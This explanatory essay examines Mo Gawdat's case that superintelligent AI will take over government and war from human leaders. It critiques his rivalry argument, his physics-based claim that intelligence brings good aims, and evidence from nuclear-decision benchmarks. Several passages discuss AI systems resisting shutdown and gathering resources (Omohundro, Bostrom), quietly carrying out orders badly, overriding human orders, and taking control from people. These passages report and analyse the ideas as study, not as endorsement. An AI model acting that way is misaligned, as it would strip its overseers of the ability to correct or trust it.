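# Mo Gawdat's hope that AI will replace human leaders

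## What Gawdat claims and why he distrusts human leaders

Mo Gawdat, an Egyptian-born technology executive and author, argues that humanity will do better once artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the major decisions in government and war from human leaders. He spent seven years as Google's vice president for emerging markets, then became chief business officer of Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects. He has since written popular books on happiness and on AI. His first book on AI, *Scary Smart*, came out in 2021, and a successor, *Alive*, is due in 2027. He has made much of his case for AI rulers in long podcast interviews, so readers have to piece the argument together.

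He put the claim most plainly on 4 August 2025, when the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett interviewed him for *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!*, an episode of Bartlett's podcast The Diary of a CEO. Gawdat said the only way to a better place is for "the evil people at the top to be ...". He thinks leaders, not the public, will make this change, because a country that keeps human commanders will lose its advantage over a rival that replaces them with AI. He calls this the second dilemma.

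AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or beats people across most mental tasks. Gawdat uses the term loosely. He told Bartlett that AGI would arrive by 2026 at the latest, but later in the same conversation he said that for him it had already happened, since AI could do everything he could do and do it better. He wants superintelligence in charge, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. A superintelligent ruler with bad aims would be worse than a bad president, so his proposal depends on successful alignment, which means making an AI's aims match what people want or what is good for them. Gawdat believes that high intelligence naturally tends towards good aims, and he supports this view with an argument borrowed from physics.

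### How the claim developed

Gawdat traces his worry about AI to an experiment at Google X. Engineers had set up a farm of robotic arms in front of baskets of children's toys and left the arms to work out how to grip. The arms failed for a long time. Then one Friday he saw one pick up a soft yellow ball, and by Monday every arm could do it. He told Bartlett in 2023, in The Diary of a CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, that this was when he decided to leave.

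In *Scary Smart*, Gawdat based his forecast on what he called inevitables: nobody will stop AI, it will become far smarter than people (a billion times smarter by 2045, he guessed), and bad things will happen. The book still held that its readers could do a good deal to shape the outcome. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, the scientist Camilla Pang praised it as the shake people need "to take back our agency over AI". In 2023 Gawdat still said that a utopia was possible, perhaps likely, and that people could affect whether it came. He also repeated a warning from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that nobody has a way to make sure AI will have our interests in mind.

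His complaint about humanity in that interview was mild. He said people are clever enough to build an aircraft that takes them to Sydney to surf but not one that spares the planet, so a little more intelligence would help. By August 2025 his complaint had become moral, and he spoke of evil, greed and ego as well as stupidity. More intelligence is an obvious cure for stupidity but a much less obvious one for greed.

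He told Bartlett in 2025 that he had changed his mind on two points. When they discussed *Scary Smart*, he had believed people could still alter the course, but he now thought a period of dystopia was certain. He had also begun building AI products, including a relationship service called Emma Love, partly in the hope of teaching future AI rulers what humans care about. A June 2026 interview with him was billed by its makers as his explanation of why he wants a machine smarter than humanity in control.

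Gawdat's book *Alive* should set out these views in order, but its publication has been delayed. An Edinburgh bookshop listed it for 15 October 2026. By late November, a Swedish bookseller listed the hardback for 25 February 2027, with a new subtitle, and an Australian one listed the ebook for 2 March. The Australian description outlines three parts, covering how AI went wrong, the hard times, and a utopia that comes "when we trust the tech". Neither description mentions handing government to AI. The Swedish description includes a line that a dystopian future is not inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with what Gawdat told Bartlett. He may not have written that line, since publishers write blurbs to sell books.

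### Dystopia first, then utopia

Gawdat expects 12 to 15 bad years. He saw signs of them in 2024 and predicted more for 2026 and a clear downturn in 2027, which would put the end around 2039 to 2042. He sums up the damage with the acronym FACE RIPS, which stands for freedom, accountability, human connection and equality, economics, reality, innovation and business, and power.

Power drives most of the rest. Gawdat argues that AI concentrates power in the few who own the computing platforms, while cheap technology also spreads it to people who never had any. His example is the Houthis in Yemen, who can send a $3,000 drone against a warship worth hundreds of millions. Because the powerful cannot tell where the next threat will come from, he expects them to respond with surveillance and forced compliance, which would cost ordinary people their freedom.

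In Gawdat's economic forecast, AI takes office work first, and robots take manual work some years later. Governments keep the unemployed alive on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Gawdat doubts that the payment would last. Owners who no longer need workers would see them as a cost and pay them less and less, until society resembled the film *Elysium*, in which the rich live apart from everybody else.

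He calls all this a human dystopia that uses AI. The core problem, he says, is that "super intelligent AI is reporting to stupid leaders", and the dystopia will end when the leaders stop giving the orders. After that, he expects robots and nearly free energy to bring the price of most goods close to zero. Nobody would need a job, and people would spend their days with family and friends, in nature, or building whatever they liked. He describes this as close to socialism, "communism that functions", but insists that he is a capitalist.

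Gawdat told Bartlett that there was no escaping the dark period, but said a few minutes later that the power to change course lay completely within our hands. He seems to mean that people could avoid it but will not. That makes the forecast a judgement about political will, and such judgements can quickly turn out wrong in either direction. Gawdat acknowledged the uncertainty, saying that anyone who claims to be able to predict the future is arrogant and that he was begging to be wrong. He was not consistently modest, though. He said he was not sure about anything just after dismissing the idea that new jobs would replace the old ones as "absolute crap".

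His record gives some reason to take the caveat seriously. In 2023 he told Bartlett that GPT-5, OpenAI's next large model, could be a few months away and might have an IQ of 1,600. He was right that models would become more capable, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, more than two years later.

### War, money and the story told afterwards

Gawdat's complaint against leaders begins with the profits to be made from war. He says the largest fortunes come from lending money rather than making things, and that war gives governments their strongest reason to borrow. He also says weapons lose their value over 10 to 30 years, and the arms industry needs to clear out old ones to sell new ones. He concludes that many current wars are a way to use up old stock.

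Bartlett objected that lenders cannot declare war and need a president to do it. Gawdat replied that war is decided first and the story is made up afterwards. He said leaders tell the public they are bringing freedom to another country, as with Iraq, and the public, whom he calls gullible cheerleaders, applauds.

This explains how governments sell a war, which historians of Iraq would hardly dispute, but not how lenders or arms makers get a government to start one. Gawdat's method throughout is to "follow the money", which can identify who gained from a war but doesn't show that they helped cause it.

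The only figure he gives for the weapons step is also doubtful. He puts the cost of the current American arsenal at $24 to 26 trillion, based on a search by Trixie, the AI character he works with. He also estimates that the United States spends about a trillion dollars a year on its military. At that rate, the arsenal would have taken up the entire military budget for about 25 years, leaving nothing for soldiers' pay or fuel.

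Gawdat recognises deterrence as a motive besides profit, but he thinks the nine nuclear powers already have enough of it. That may be true of those nine, but Ukraine had no nuclear weapons when Russia invaded it in 2022, and European governments have rearmed since then largely for fear of a further attack. A theory in which wars and arms budgets serve lenders does not easily explain a country that buys weapons because a neighbour has invaded it.

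Gawdat contrasts the few at the top with nearly everyone else. He guesses that 98% of the people he knows would never hit someone in the face and, if hit, would defend themselves without striking back. When Bartlett remarked that our ancestors killed each other a lot, Gawdat objected that a very small number of generals and tribal chiefs had ordered large numbers of people to kill.

Gawdat does not think everyone at the top is bad. He knows Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, and Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI research, and he calls them ethical men who have no choice but to press on. This is hard to reconcile with his talk of evil people. If decent executives act as their position requires, the position is at fault, and any replacement, human or artificial, would face the same pressures.

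Gawdat calls those pressures a mindset of scarcity, the belief that there is never enough, so one side can gain only if another loses. He finds nothing wrong with AI itself, and he repeated the point at a press conference in Baku at the start of December 2026. He said that AI makes abundance possible and that the main obstacle is institutional and cultural, since those who manage the existing system may have little incentive to change it (Kemelova, 2026, *Mo Gawdat Calls for Rethinking Education in Age of AI*).

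### What the military budget could buy

To show how badly leaders choose, Gawdat compares global military spending with the cost of ending the world's worst miseries. He puts military spending in 2024 at $2.71 trillion and gives the following costs as shares of that total.

| What the money would achieve | Share of military spending | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| End extreme poverty | 10–12% | $271–325 billion |
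| End hunger | under 4% | under $108 billion |
| Free health care for everyone | 10–12% | $271–325 billion |
| Combat climate change meaningfully | 100% | $2.71 trillion |

Gawdat's total is sound. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which keeps the standard count, put world military spending in 2024 at $2.718 trillion. Gawdat also mentioned $2.4 trillion, which is roughly the institute's figure for 2023. He was wrong to say the money goes on things to explode, because the institute also counts wages, pensions and running costs.

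The price Gawdat gave in a podcast for ending extreme poverty is roughly in line with published research. Roshni Sahoo, Paul Niehaus and other economists estimated in 2025 that cash payments could come close to ending it for about 0.3% of the world's yearly output. That is a little over $300 billion, which is inside or just above his range. His figure for ending hunger, "less than 4%" of world military spending, fits two estimates. The World Food Programme's 2025 estimate was $93 billion a year, about 3.4% of that spending, and the Ceres2030 research project's 2020 estimate was $33 billion a year in extra spending.

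The health figure of $271 to 325 billion a year is too small to give every person on the planet free health care. Spread over some eight billion people, it comes to between $33 and $40 each. Added to what governments already spend, it might extend basic services in poor countries.

Gawdat is right that governments could afford to end extreme poverty and hunger for a modest part of what they spend on their armies, and that they have not done so. This is a serious criticism of their priorities, but it doesn't support his account of why wars happen. Money alone would also not be enough, because many of the hungriest people live where fighting keeps food from reaching them.

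### Whether the hunger for power is in everyone

Bartlett doubted that money was the real motive, calling it a measuring stick for power. He had already argued that people with high status had more mates and more children long before money existed, so humans inherited a desire for status that no amount of wealth satisfies. In his view, this desire leads billionaires to buy newspapers and may lead prime ministers to go to war. If he is right, abundance will not bring peace, because even if everyone can have a yacht, people will still compete for the top position, which only one person can hold.

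Gawdat accepted the point about the measuring stick and agreed that there would be more war even after money had stopped mattering, but he denied that the craving for more is part of human nature. He argued that humans succeeded because they could form tribes, and that most of them want to hug their children, eat well, and love and be loved. He blamed the craving on the media and on manufacturers who, after the Second World War, had to persuade families with enough that they lacked something. He said that viewers would choose harmony over a tyrant if asked. Bartlett said he was sure they would, but that the people who lead the world would not, and Gawdat agreed.

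By then Gawdat and Bartlett disagreed less than they seemed to. Both think the people who reach the top crave power, but they differ about everyone else. Gawdat has thin evidence for his view, only his acquaintances and an imagined poll. If he is right, though, most people would govern decently, and a country could improve its leadership by choosing leaders differently, for instance by lot, as ancient Athens did for most of its offices. Bartlett's gloomier view is a better argument for AI rulers, because if everyone craves power, replacing leaders with other people won't solve the problem.

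Bartlett also asked whether a society without hierarchies was possible. Gawdat replied that AI would make everyone equal. Someone with an IQ of 100 who borrows 4,000 points from an AI ends up at 4,100, and someone who starts at 130 ends up at 4,130, so he said the difference between them no longer matters. But IQ scores rank people against other people, with 100 as the average, and a score of 4,000 has no defined meaning. More importantly, his argument assumes that everyone gets the same AI, though earlier in the conversation he had said that a handful of platform owners would hold the "digital soil" on which everything grows and would fight to keep others from getting it.

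Gawdat's case for replacing bad leaders with AI also rests on the claim that people have no means of removing them. He told Bartlett that nobody at the top can be held to account any longer. International courts speak of war crimes, but the wars go on. Donald Trump imposed tariffs without consulting Congress, and his administration declined to release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Gawdat quoted an Arabic proverb in which a ruler tells his critics to ride their highest horse, because he will not change his mind.

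Some of this now looks wrong. In November 2025, three months after the interview, Congress voted almost unanimously to order the release of the Epstein files, and Trump signed the bill. Voters in Britain and the United States had voted out the governing party in 2024. Gawdat himself told Bartlett that if everyone in Britain demanded a serious discussion of AI "there will be a shift", which suggests he doesn't believe the public is powerless. A narrower version of his complaint is stronger. The new governments in London and Washington both raised military spending, and a voter who wanted that money to go to the poor would have had trouble finding a large party in either country that offered it.

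## Why he thinks rivalry will force leaders to hand over to AI

Gawdat thinks leaders will give up power to AI to avoid losing to a rival, not because anyone talks them into it. He explains how through what he calls the first and second dilemmas, which he set out in a 2025 interview with Geoff Nielson for Info-Tech Research Group's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*.

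The first dilemma is the AI race. Gawdat calls it a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory where two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He argues that anyone with wealth or power to protect knows that a competitor who leads in AI will take it away. America won't slow down for fear of China, nor China for fear of America, and Google and OpenAI face the same problem. In the Bartlett interview, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he said that once one company lets an AI develop its next model, every other company will do the same, and none will object that this goes too far.

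He thinks fear drives the race, and that the fear can be mistaken. American scientists built the atomic bomb because they believed Germany was building one, but Gawdat, relying on an answer from his AI character Trixie, says the Germans had given up after a few months. The German army actually dropped the idea in 1942, after more than two years of work, and the Allies were not sure of it until late 1944. His point about fear still holds, and the history also suggests a remedy, since the Americans might have acted differently if they could have seen what the Germans were doing.

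The second dilemma comes when rivals put their AI to use. Gawdat says that if one law firm adopts AI, the others must do the same or become irrelevant. Likewise, he expects a general who gets an advantage from AI in war-gaming or autonomous weapons to deploy it, and the enemy to deploy AI in reply. Countries without AI will have to side with one of the two. If an AI controls the missiles on one side, the other side cannot respond without an AI of its own, and human decisions "are taken out of the equation". He doesn't say why human officers could not respond, but the obvious reason is that they would be too slow.

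Gawdat's law firm example is weaker than he needs because competition has made the firm adopt AI without handing over control to it. A firm that uses AI for research and drafting still has partners who choose its cases and clients who decide whether to settle. Only his missile example involves a handover, which happens because of speed.

### Two stages and several dates

Gawdat expects the change to come in two stages. First, people do the work with AI's help, which he calls augmented intelligence. Then AI does it with no human involved, which he calls machine mastery or machine supremacy. As an example, he told Nielson that Trixie could not write *Alive* in the same way without him, but would be able to in a couple of years. When Bartlett asked whether people would govern alongside AI, Gawdat said they could add something at first, but asked what value they would bring once AI had an IQ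 of 60,000.

His dates for the handover vary, even within one interview. He first told Nielson that the second dilemma was 12 to 15 years away, which would mean 2037 to 2040. Some minutes later he said complete handover was 5 to 7 years away, "maybe 12 years at most". The shorter estimate would mean 2030 to 2032, during the next American president's term. He gave Bartlett only the longer range.

When Nielson also asked what he meant by "inevitable", Gawdat said the word expressed only his own conviction. He thought people could still shorten the bad period or make it milder, and he hoped for a treaty partway through.

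### When a leader would give up the choice of aims

Gawdat gives no figures for what each side stands to gain, so this example uses invented ones. Two rival states each decide whether humans or AI will command their forces. If both keep human command, each scores 3. If only one uses AI command, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. If both use AI command, each scores 2, because both have taken on the risks and neither has an advantage.

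AI command is the dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. A state that chooses it earns 4 instead of 3 against a human commander, and 2 instead of 1 against an AI. Both states therefore choose it and end up with 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept human commanders.

That is Gawdat's argument, and it works if leaders have only those two choices. But they could also let AI plan while people set the aims. Suppose this option scores 0.5 higher than AI command where decisions are slow, because people have time to reject a plan that serves the wrong purpose. Suppose it scores 1 lower where a state must act faster than people can, because the rival strikes while they are still thinking. Suppose also that a rival is equally dangerous whether its AI commands or only plans.

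| A state's choice | Score if the rival keeps human command | Score if the rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human command | 3 | 1 |
| AI command | 4 | 2 |
| AI plans, people set the aims (slow decisions) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| AI plans, people set the aims (decisions too fast for people) | 3 | 1 |

A state does best to keep people in charge of the aims when decisions are slow, and to give AI command when they are too fast for people. Any bonus, however small, produces the first result, and any penalty produces the second. The race therefore explains why leaders use AI, but unless speed decides the outcome, it doesn't explain why they would give up the choice of aims.

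Some military decisions have to be made very quickly. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. Even then, officers decide beforehand when to switch the guns to automatic. Going to war usually takes weeks or months of preparation, and so does passing a military budget. Gawdat most wants to take these slower decisions away from leaders, but rivalry puts the least pressure on leaders to hand them to AI.

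His question about an IQ of 60,000 suggests a better reply, which is that people who can no longer follow the AI's reasoning may be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one, however much time they have. There would then be no bonus for keeping them involved. Gawdat told Bartlett that this had already happened on a small scale at Google. When the system that ran the company's infrastructure requested another server, the staff supplied it without checking, because they assumed the code was probably right. A president could come to approve war plans without checking them either.

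This is a plausible route to a handover, but it depends on trust, which can grow without any rival. The process also takes time, and a leader who wants to stay in power has good reason to watch for it.

### Whose side the AI would be on

Bartlett objected that if China and the United States each had an AI leader, each country would tell its AI to make that country win. The winner would be the country that told its AI to dominate, seize resources and be selfish, and the world would have the same kind of leadership as before. Gawdat agreed that this would happen in the first stage, while AI still takes orders from human leaders.

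He thinks the later stage will be different because AIs don't see themselves as belonging to a nation. "Chinese AI" and "American AI" are human labels, he said. Bartlett tried again, saying that both Xi Jinping and Donald Trump would give national prosperity as their goal and that people would probably vote for an AI with the same goal. Gawdat told him to look up "prosperity", and Bartlett read out a definition that mentioned wealth, health and well-being. Gawdat concluded that true prosperity means everyone on Earth having those things.

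The definition leaves open whose prosperity counts. A government can want all of those things for its own citizens and be indifferent to everyone else, as many governments have been. Whether an AI would care about foreigners depends on the aims its makers manage to give it, unless Gawdat is right that intelligence itself leads to good aims.

His answer also creates a problem for the second dilemma. In the payoff example, a state gains from AI command because the AI fights for that state. An AI that did not care about nations would not give it this advantage, and a leader who expected this would not hand over the missiles. Gawdat's argument therefore requires leaders to believe that the AI is on their side and to learn that it is on everyone's side only after they have handed over control.

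A government that took Gawdat seriously would try to build an AI that stayed loyal, and would keep humans in command until it had one. He seems to have noticed this problem. He told Nielson he sometimes worried that capitalists would hear his warning and change their tactics, but he insisted, without explaining why, that the handover would come even if they did.

### One global AI and a CERN to build it

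Gawdat believes the competition will end with a single AI, or "one brain", for the whole world. Bartlett found this much more attractive than a world of rival AI leaders. He said he could not refute the idea of one responsible AI with clear instructions to make people prosperous, healthy and happy, but added that there are always unintended consequences.

Gawdat says little about how many AIs would become one. Earlier in the same conversation, he had said that companies were releasing models so close together that several superintelligent AIs might arrive within months of each other, and that a developer with a big enough lead would probably dominate. That would leave one AI, but it would belong to the winner, which raises the danger of its owners seizing power. He hinted at a gentler route when he told Nielson that one side's AI could communicate with the other's in a microsecond. But fast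 communication doesn't remove a conflict of aims, and two AIs working for hostile states might use it to bargain or bluff.

He would prefer countries to build the single AI together from the start. For a year and a half before the Bartlett interview, he had been calling for a "CERN of AI", after the European physics laboratory where scientists from many countries share an accelerator that no country could easily afford alone. He wants a government such as Abu Dhabi's or Saudi Arabia's to host the world's AI scientists while they build AI for everyone. He says the threat of mutually assured destruction led the nuclear powers to sign treaties, while the prospect of mutually assured prosperity led countries to build CERN and the space station. He would like countries to cooperate on AI for shared prosperity before a disaster makes them cooperate out of fear.

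CERN is an easy case for international cooperation, because a country loses nothing when its neighbours learn about particles. A closer comparison for AI is the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected. Gawdat told Bartlett that the one remaining challenge was to persuade dictators and the very rich to give up their power. He suggested offering them anything they wanted in return, including more yachts, which would make pressure from rivals unnecessary if it worked.

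Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a less demanding plan in a 2023 post quoted in *AI is gutting workforces* (Burleigh, 2025). An international body, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, would have the power to audit AI systems and limit their use. Each country would keep its own AI but could learn what the others were doing, which the Americans could not do with the German bomb. The plan might also keep people in command. In the payoff example, two states that could check each other's promises could both keep human command and score 3. Such a treaty would ease the pressure that Gawdat relies on to remove bad leaders.

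### What governments have handed over so far

Albania has gone furthest towards handing over to AI, though only in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI "minister" called Diella to clean up the state's buying of goods and services. He promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible". But Diella was not in the new cabinet the president approved. The German broadcaster DW reported that the decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, which has no legal existence. Diella then told parliament it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025).

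A year later, Diella's work on tenders was still mostly a plan. Rama said the system would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers and supervise the drafting of specifications and the assessment of bids. But the government's summary, in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says humans will still make the decisions. Albania's economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Brojka (2026) argues in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* that the ambition has outpaced the legal, institutional and technical groundwork.

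Rama was responding to corruption at home and to Albania's hopes of joining the European Union, so the case offers little evidence about rivalry between states. But it does show that a leader can get the publicity of an AI minister without giving up any authority.

The United States and China, the two countries at the centre of Gawdat's race, have moved away from handing over control to AI, at least in their public statements. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording quoted by Firstpost (2024). China had never said this before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

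Neither country gave up much by making the promise. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, as Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. The statement is not binding, as the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) pointed out within days. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that both countries have been exploring AI in the rest of nuclear command, control and communications. An AI that shaped what a president saw in a crisis could influence the decision without either country breaking the promise.

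Trump and Xi went further in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He added that competition over AI would not affect this, in remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

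On Gawdat's theory, competition should break such an agreement. The agreement has not yet faced that test, and his earliest date for the handover is still four years off. The wording would also be easy to get round, because a person who presses a button to approve an AI's plan counts as involved, and a government can decide for itself which operations are major. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

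The American armed forces are adopting AI quickly, as the first dilemma predicts. Early in 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, signed a strategy for an "AI-first" force, with more AI in training, intelligence and combat systems. He described this as a race to win. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026), a Chinese state television report, covers the strategy and retells a story that CNN broke that September. An American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and the resulting report described the ship as carrying nuclear material. The military was preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the intelligence and found that AI had helped to write it.

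Chinese state television has an interest in making American military AI look reckless, but the incident fits the slow case in the payoff example. AI did part of the work, and a person with the authority to stop the operation caught the mistake just in time. Boarding a ship can wait while an officer rereads a report, but an officer with missiles on the way would not have had time to do that.

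## Why he thinks a superintelligent AI would govern well

If rivalry forced leaders to hand power to AI, people would be better off only if the AI governed better than those leaders had. Gawdat is sure it would. He argues from physics that high intelligence avoids waste, and therefore killing. He also thinks that people do more good as they become more intelligent, except around the level of intelligence he attributes to politicians, and that AI will learn decent values from the majority of people, whom he considers decent.

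### Entropy and waste

Gawdat starts from entropy, a measure of disorder that tends to grow in any system left to itself. If he drops a mug of tea, he told Bartlett, it will break, and the tea will almost never splash back into the mug. A garden that nobody tends becomes a jungle. He says the role of intelligence is to bring order, and that the more intelligent a being is, the less it wastes in the process. He calls this the minimum energy principle. Someone who can build a business for $200,000, for example, won't spend a million. He said on The Diary of a CEO that a superintelligent AI would therefore not kill a million people, because that is "a waste of energy, explosives, money, power and people".

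Intelligent beings and refrigerators both create order, but under the second law of thermodynamics they also create more disorder elsewhere. A refrigerator heats the kitchen as it cools the milk, and a data centre turns its electricity into waste heat. An AI that brought order to the whole planet would still increase the total entropy of the universe. Order in the physicist's sense, by which a block of ice is more orderly than a pond full of fish, also has little to do with good government.

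Under the textbook minimum energy principle, the internal energy of a closed system with fixed entropy and volume falls to its lowest possible value as the system reaches equilibrium, the state in which nothing further changes. A living body reaches equilibrium only after it dies. Physicists can use the principle to predict where a system will settle, but not what an agent will aim at.

An AI that cared only about saving energy would even have a reason to kill people, because killing them takes far less energy than keeping them alive. The food an adult eats in a day, about 2,000 kilocalories, holds as much energy as two kilograms of TNT. Over a year that comes to 730 kilograms, not counting the energy used for heating and driving.

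Gawdat presumably doesn't mean it literally. His list of what a massacre wastes ends with people, and only someone who already values people would count their deaths as waste. We can compare the efficiency of different ways to reach a goal only after someone has chosen the goal.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the goal an AI is given. A hospital has 1,000 patients waiting for treatment and asks an AI to clear the list with the least waste. Treating them all costs £2 million, while changing the rules so that they drop off the list costs £10,000. Both plans clear the list, so the AI changes the rules and saves £1.99 million. If the hospital had asked it to make the patients well, the AI would have treated them, because changing the rules would not have helped. A more intelligent AI might find a way to treat everyone for £1 million, but it might also find a way to change the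 rules for £5,000, which would still be the cheaper way to clear the list.

During the interview, Bartlett asked whether an AI designed for efficiency would object to the demands people make on health and social services. Gawdat said it definitely would, and that it would also stop Bartlett flying between London and California. Bartlett then suggested that it wouldn't want him to have children, because that would be inefficient.

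Gawdat replied that this assumes life is an inefficiency, which is how humans think but not how nature works. He said the smarter way to create abundance is through abundance. In his example, nature produces more deer instead of protecting them by killing the tigers. The tigers eat the weakest deer, and the tigers' droppings feed the trees whose leaves the deer eat.

This attractive picture gives up the argument from waste, because nature is wasteful. A cod lays millions of eggs, and nearly all of them die. Gawdat has replaced efficiency with the goal of more life, and he hasn't explained why an AI would adopt it. That goal is also less kind than it sounds, since the herd does well while the tigers eat the weakest deer. A government that followed this model would look after the species but might neglect the patients on the waiting list.

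### Whether intelligence brings good aims with it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the objection in general form in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A superintelligent AI could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the digits of pi, and it would use its great skill at planning and prediction to pursue that goal.

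Gawdat says that superior intelligence is altruistic by definition, and one possible exception is enough to refute that claim. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could have bad aims. He doesn't show that this is likely, and an AI trained on human writing may be much less strange than his example of an AI that counts grains of sand.

Bostrom added a second idea, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. The sand counter will count more sand if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and obtains more computers. The idea builds on *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He argued that a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off and would gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special care.

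Omohundro also expected such systems to use their resources efficiently. Gawdat treats efficiency as a sign of good aims, but on Omohundro's account an AI would be efficient whatever its aims were.

Gawdat used to hold a similar view. According to Shortform's *Scary Smart Book Overview*, he predicted in his 2021 book that AI would always want to feel safer and to gain more resources and creative freedom. He also warned that an AI might treat its task as its purpose in life and accept trade-offs that people would not, which is the hospital problem. His later argument from physics doesn't solve it.

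His best defence comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If reason can discover moral truths, as it discovers mathematical ones, a superintelligence should discover more of them than people have. Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), compared reasoning to an escalator. People begin by justifying their conduct to their own group, and the same reasoning leads them to consider the interests of strangers and animals, which they hadn't intended. An AI that reasoned this way might reject a cruel order as it would reject an arithmetic error. Gawdat predicts something like this. He said an AI would eventually reply "That's the wrong objective" if leaders told it to reduce humanity from seven billion people to one.

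For this to work, the AI must both find the moral truth and act on it. People can know that an act is wrong and still do it, as many fraudsters do. Realists in the Kantian tradition reply that a fully rational agent could not do something it saw a decisive reason not to do. They may be right, but philosophers have argued about this for more than two centuries, so it is a weak basis for trusting an AI to govern. Gawdat might also object to what the moral truth turned out to be. If happiness were all that mattered, a moral AI might try to replace people with beings that were happier and needed fewer resources.

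Gawdat also expects the AI to object openly. An AI with moral doubts about an order could instead carry it out badly and say nothing, and the people who gave the order might not notice.

### A curve that dips at politicians

In his interview for Info-Tech Research Group, Gawdat described a curve that relates intelligence to its effect on the world. He said that more intelligence at first does more good, but the effect turns negative when people are intelligent enough to become politicians or corporate leaders but not intelligent enough to talk to their enemies. With still more intelligence the curve rises again, and he placed superintelligence far along it.

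Gawdat gave no measurements, and nobody could have measured the most important part of the curve, because no person has ever been that intelligent. His example of a better kind of mind is Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Gawdat calls him one of the most intelligent people he has worked with, and says Page understood that nobody needs to be evil to win. But Page ran Google for years, so he was a corporate leader too and would seem to fall in the curve's dip.

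Power explains the dip at least as well as intelligence does. A president does more damage than a professor mainly because a president commands an army. If that is the reason, an AI in charge of every army could do more harm than any president, however intelligent it was.

### Raising Superman

Gawdat's last argument is that how an AI behaves depends on how it is raised. He compares AI to Superman, an infant with enormous powers who arrives from another planet. The child becomes a hero because his adoptive parents teach him to protect and serve. If they had taught him to rob banks, he would have become a supervillain. Gawdat says the programmers who write an AI's code are like the parents left behind on the other planet. The adoptive parents are everyone whose words and actions end up in the training data, the material from which an AI learns.

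Gawdat knows that the internet is full of cruelty, but he thinks an AI should judge humanity by the billions who disapprove of a school shooting, not by the one person who commits it. He asks his audience to show AI their good side, hoping that if enough people behave well in public, AI will come to doubt that the headlines represent humanity.

Nielson wondered whether AI's real parents might be the people in power, who could raise it to concentrate their power further. Gawdat agreed that those people mostly direct AI towards "killing, spying, gambling and selling". But he thinks their influence will fade as models increasingly learn from the output of other models, and he expects AI to become like a teenager who asks why their parents are so stupid.

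Gawdat's comparison with Superman is hard to reconcile with his argument from physics. Early in the Nielson interview, he said that intelligence has "no polarity" and that applying it for good brings abundance while applying it for evil destroys everyone. Later he said that superior intelligence is altruistic by definition. He could resolve this by saying that intelligence is neutral up to some level and good beyond it, as his curve implies. But then the supervillain would also become good as his intelligence grew, and a good upbringing would be unnecessary in the long run.

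Gawdat told Nielson that AI will get to the right place even if people do nothing to influence it. But an AI that rejects people's faults could also reject their kindness. Coulson describes Gawdat's position more cautiously in *The AI apocalypse or awakening?*, the notes to a podcast episode with him. Coulson writes that a superior AI might protect what exists instead of seeking power if it has clear moral guidance. That claim is more believable, but the outcome would depend heavily on who guides the AI.

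### How AI models behave in simulated wars

Gawdat imagines a general who orders an AI army to kill a million people. The AI asks the general why he is so stupid and says it can talk to the enemy's AI "in a microsecond" and prevent the war. Researchers have tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in simplified versions of this situation.

The largest of these tests is fairly encouraging. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to advise governments in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. The models more often recommended threatening to use them, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

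But the advice was inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues point out that some of that difference may be sound strategy. Still, Gawdat expects AIs to rise above nations, and these models often based their answers on the policies of the nation they were advising.

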